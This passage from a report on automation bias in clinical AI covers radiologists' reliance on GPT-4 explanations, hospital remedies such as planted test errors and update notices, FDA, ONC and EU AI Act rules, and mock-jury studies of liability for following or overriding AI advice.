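| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice errors. The comparison with the five-item list supports this, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone does not, because radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with or without the reasoning. They did better with the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone because they followed correct advice more often and because more of the advice was correct.

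GPT-4 gave different answers in the three formats, so radiologists in different groups did not face the same mistakes. The rates for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared in an analysis of only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but it remained in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. A list of possible diagnoses may still be risky because it can discourage doctors from considering anything that is not on it, even though it looks like the careful reasoning they learn in training.

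An explanation is most likely to expose an error when the reader can check it on the spot. In a non-medical example from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. A language model's explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. The questions contained everything needed to test the model's argument, whereas a photograph of a mole gives a lay person much less to check an explanation against.

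Showing the AI's searches and calculations might make its reasoning easier to check. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared outputs for 315 difficult cases. In 84% of cases, they trusted the reasoning of a model that showed its searches and calculations, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. They ranked its answer first among three models in 154 cases, and 49 of those answers (32%) were wrong. A first-place ranking may mean only that the other answers looked worse, but the result shows that physicians can trust a wrong conclusion when the AI shows its work. Citations carry the same risk. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians defended far fewer of their right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

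### Validation, feedback, planted errors and update notices

Four other remedies follow from the ways clinicians come to trust a system too much, but the evidence for them is less direct than a trial would provide.

Local validation replaces a vendor's accuracy figure with one from the hospital's own patients. After Wong and colleagues tested the Epic model, Michigan and Oregon could each have told their nurses how often a flagged patient there had sepsis. But overall accuracy figures did not improve decisions in Wang's study, so a single hospital-wide result may be more useful for choosing a product or an alert threshold than for judging one patient. Results for separate groups of patients would be more useful on the ward. Announcing that a hospital has validated a tool is also a cue to trust it, and staff may then trust it for patients the test did not include.

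Another problem is that clinicians seldom learn which of the recommendations they accepted were wrong. Feedback on their own decisions addresses this, but revealing the answers may not be enough. Choudhury's participants learned the answer after every case but got no better at rejecting wrong recommendations. Feedback would be more useful if it showed clinicians what the wrong recommendations they accepted had in common, such as a type of patient or a missing laboratory result.

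A clinician's feedback report should include the right advice she rejected as well as the wrong advice she accepted. If it shows only the wrong advice she accepted, she may learn to reject more advice, whether right or wrong. One month may also provide too few cases to estimate her error rate well. A clinician who accepted three of five wrong recommendations in a month might have a long-run rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. A department could pool its results to estimate rates and use individual cases for teaching.

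Planted test errors could keep clinicians alert when real errors are rare. In the flight simulations, people caught more of the software's failures when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. A hospital could insert occasional wrong recommendations and reveal them as soon as the clinician responded, before anyone acted on them. If 40 clinicians each received one a week, the hospital would have 400 results after ten weeks, enough to estimate how often clinicians accept such errors to within about 5 percentage points.

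Planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones, or clinicians will learn to recognise the tests. Some should be omissions, made by removing a correct mark from a scan, because a clinician who checks only what the tool marks will never find what it misses. The main drawback is that clinicians may start to doubt correct advice, so the hospital should also measure how often they accept it. Using past patients' cases in training sessions would avoid the danger to current patients, but clinicians would know they were being tested.

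Notices of software changes let clinicians know when a tool's past record is no longer a good guide to its accuracy. A clinician who relies on a long record may be slow to realize that an update has made the tool worse, but a notice could prompt her to start a new count of its right and wrong answers at once. The notice would be more useful if it also described what had changed.

A hospital can check how an update changes an AI tool's accuracy by running the old and new versions on the same past patients. If they give different yes-or-no answers for 40 of 1,000 patients, staff need to establish the diagnosis only in those 40 to learn which version is more accurate. If the new version is right in 25 of them and the old one in 15, the update has raised accuracy by one percentage point but also introduced 15 new errors. A notice describing those 15 patients would help clinicians more than one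 announcing an improvement. Clinicians would come to ignore notices if they received too many, as they do with alerts, so a hospital should send them only for changes that affect decisions.

### Which remedies suit trust from experience or promotion

Feedback, planted errors and update notices mainly correct trust that comes from experience. They make clinicians aware of errors missing from their own experience with the tool, or aware that this experience no longer applies. They would do little for a nurse on her first day with a tool, because her trust can come only from what others have told her.

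Local validation is better suited to correcting trust that comes from promotion, because it tests the vendor's claim. The accuracy figure in Qazi's nudge was also meant to correct expectations, but such figures can inflate them instead. A physician who reads that a model is 90% accurate may think of the one answer in ten that is wrong, or she may be impressed, as a vendor advertising that figure would hope. A tool's record on similar patients can correct both kinds of trust. It gives a new user information she has not had time to gain from experience, and it shows where an advertised average does not apply.

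Warning lights, withholding advice and requiring clinicians to decide first all limit the effect of misplaced trust in a particular case, wherever that trust came from. Hospitals rarely know why their clinicians trust a tool, so these remedies are a sensible place to start. They remain untested against strong trust built by experience or marketing, because the physicians in Qazi's and Everett's trials did not first spend months with a reliable system or hear a vendor's case for it.

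## Rules on vendors' claims and liability for following or overriding AI

Hospitals can adopt most of these remedies without waiting for a regulator. They have less control over what vendors claim and disclose, or how a court would judge a doctor who followed or ignored an AI tool. The law on these points can affect both how much clinicians trust a system and how readily they follow one they do not trust.

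### Which software the FDA reviews

In the United States, the FDA oversees decision support software only if it counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains which software does not. To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, laboratory signals or patterns such as heart tracings.
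- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result, or from sources such as published guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that marks mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device. The FDA normally expects exempt software to offer several options, but under the new guidance it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers only one, if no other option is clinically appropriate. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history can qualify. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), an analysis by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, concludes that the change lets more products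 reach the market without FDA review.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors explain in plain language what the software is for, how they developed it, which patients' data they used and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data for the patient. This is much of what a clinician would need to judge a vendor's claim, but the recommendations are not binding.

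The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for treating urgent decisions differently, since a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the software's advice. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device. A sepsis alert seems to belong with the regulated programs, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not settled when a decision is "time critical".

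### Being able to review advice, and reviewing it

The independent-review test concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so the software still passes if she never opens the explanation. Lyell's students had a drug reference at hand and still missed many dangerous drugs. Reviewing the basis for the advice may not be enough either, since Chanda's physicians examined plausible sources and were often still misled by them.

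In the FDA's defence, no regulator can watch what clinicians do with every recommendation, and clinicians cannot review reasoning that a vendor keeps secret. The agency also recommends showing the most useful information first and says some developers may need to test whether users can, in practice, review the basis for a recommendation.

Such a test could answer the objection if it included wrong recommendations. A vendor could show some clinicians the basis for each recommendation and hide it from others, then compare how many errors each group caught. The FDA leaves the design of these tests open. As a result, a vendor can sell software without having to show that clinicians catch its mistakes, even when its safety depends on their checking it.

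### What clearance certifies

To get clearance through the usual 510(k) route, a company must show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. Approval is a separate, more demanding route that requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Neither certifies that a tool will be as accurate at a particular hospital as it was in the company's tests, or that clinicians will notice when it is wrong. Clearance does not normally certify that a device benefits patients either, since companies have tested very few cleared AI devices for their effect on patient outcomes.

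A product may lack clearance because it is exempt, not because it failed a review. The FDA has not assessed the accuracy of exempt products. Patients in Zhu's study gave regulatory approval about as much weight as high performance, but a clinician who did the same would be giving approval too much weight.

Clearance is also weak evidence of how a device will perform years later, after the hospital's patients or equipment have changed. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI devices. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because hospitals find it hard to detect flaws in systems they cannot inspect.

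Federal certification of electronic health records can cause similar confusion. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites a survey in which 99% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2024. Certification covers functions such as electronic prescribing and record exchange, but it does not mean that the government has tested the accuracy of a sepsis model inside the system.

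### Disclosure in health records, and deceptive advertising

For about two years, certification did at least require vendors to disclose how such a model worked. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, encouraged clinicians to ask for this information by saying "show me the source attributes!" (*DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, 2024).

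ONC's final HTI-5 rule abolishes the requirement from 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that the rule also ends developers' duty under the programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC made the change because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information.

Low readership would not be surprising, and it would add to the doubt about whether clinicians review what vendors show them. But developers bore the cost of the disclosures, so their account of low readership needs independent confirmation. The disclosures can also protect patients even if few clinicians read them. For example, a children's hospital can decide against buying a model because one member of its purchasing committee notices that the vendor never tested it on children. The California Attorney General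 (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label and argued that they can reveal whether a tool is likely to give biased results.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small rural hospital will probably have less bargaining power than a large chain. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

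Consumer-protection law fills part of the gap because it prohibits deceptive advertising whether or not the product is a medical device. The Texas attorney general, for example, reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its advertised error rate. Such enforcement usually comes after hospitals have bought the product, and it works best when outsiders can find out how the vendor calculated its figure. With fewer required disclosures, misleading figures will be harder to challenge.

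### The EU rule that names automation bias

The FDA uses the concept of automation bias to help decide which software it will regulate, whereas the European Union's AI Act addresses it through rules on system design. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

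Other articles require providers to tell users how accurate a system is and what could make it less accurate. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such authority would have mattered to Beebe, the California nurse who drew a patient's blood because she feared discipline for overriding a sepsis alert.

These duties do not yet apply. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. For AI in products that need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

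When the duties apply, making clinicians aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in Lahore. The Act does not prescribe a remedy, so a provider could add a warning to the manual or build in something closer to the case-by-case signals that have done better in trials. Whether the article changes what clinicians do will depend largely on whether regulators accept a warning in the manual as sufficient.

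### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors would judge a radiologist who overruled an AI system, and published the study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The 1,334 participants were eligible for jury duty in the United States, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, reported figures from the study.

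The researchers described two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The AI had either flagged the abnormality or agreed with the radiologist that there was none. Some participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

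The two percentages include many participants who would have blamed the radiologist anyway, so they overstate the effect of the AI's disagreement. Because the AI was right in both cases when it disagreed, the experiment shows the legal risk of overruling correct advice. It does not test how jurors would treat a doctor who harmed a patient by following incorrect advice.

Participants who saw the AI's error rate were less likely to side with the patient. A hospital's own validation figures might therefore help protect its staff. More than four-fifths of the patients the Epic model flagged at Michigan did not have sepsis, and a juror who knew this could understand why a nurse had doubted one alert. If a tool is rarely wrong, seeing its error rate might make jurors less forgiving.

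Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged the error. In one version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist read the scan once. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's output and again after the AI flagged it. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% after reading it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

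The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants in total. If half of them read each version, the gap of about 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a second reading probably reduces blame. But participants in both experiments judged summaries of invented cases, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and has to agree on a verdict.

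### Accepting advice for fear of a lawsuit

If doctors expect real juries to react like these participants, they have a reason to follow AI advice they do not believe. Suppose an AI tool flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and it is right about five. If she overrules it every time, she misses disease in five patients, who could sue. If she orders follow-up tests for all 100, 95 patients get tests they did not need, but few of them are likely to sue. Ordering every test could be legally safer for her even if the tests did more harm than good overall.

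Bernstein calls this kind of response "defensive medicine", and Penn State quotes a warning about biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". The radiologist might report almost no trust in the AI on a questionnaire, even though she accepted all 100 flags, which would look like strong trust in the hospital's records.

A radiologist's behaviour could also change when the AI flags nothing. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too, so she has less to fear from a jury if she and the tool both overlook a cancer. Taib's breast-screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers their tool had missed, and the prospect of a more lenient jury gives radiologists little reason to search harder for them.

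Fear of liability could also push doctors the other way, toward ignoring AI advice. Malpractice law generally asks whether a doctor met the accepted standard of care, which suggests that following unusual AI advice is legally riskier than ignoring it. An early legal analysis of eight scenarios, described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care. Richard Anderson, who heads a large US malpractice insurer, gives a similar warning about unusual advice in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). A doctor who heeded such warnings might reject good advice simply because it was unusual.

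An earlier mock-jury study suggests that this risk is smaller than lawyers feared. Researchers from Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected AI advice to give a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy (Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*). Stremitzer, one of the researchers, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that following AI advice creates less risk of liability than might be expected.

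In the same article, he advises physicians to accept an AI recommendation when in doubt, but to reject it if they strongly believe it is wrong, because doing so could prevent harm. This advice protects doctors from lawsuits, but they most need to check a recommendation when they are in doubt.

Neither group of researchers measured what clinicians do, so the link between fear of a lawsuit and acceptance of AI advice remains a plausible prediction. Anderson has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far. Doctors may still act on the risk they imagine, as Beebe acted on the hospital rule she believed existed.

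### Moving responsibility to vendors and hospitals

Physicians are currently the main target of blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. Vendors thus have reason to stress that the clinician decides, both to limit their liability and because the clinician's independence can help keep software outside the FDA's device rules.

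Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warns that British doctors could also be accused of negligence for rejecting good AI advice and sued for following bad advice. Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the UK's Consumer Protection Act, which makes it harder to hold the manufacturer responsible. The law is not fully settled.

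In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians who decline to follow AI, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants vendors to pay when a defective product harms a patient, and hospitals to share responsibility when they require staff to use a product. These laws would reduce the legal pressure on doctors to follow AI advice they distrust. Vendors would have a stronger reason to make careful claims if they were liable for harm.

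The association also wants to protect physicians from liability when they use a tool as intended and harm a patient as a result. This is fair to a doctor who could not have detected the tool's error. But if the protection also covered errors she could easily have found, it would remove one of her reasons to look for them. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the protection depend on whether she had the time and information to check.
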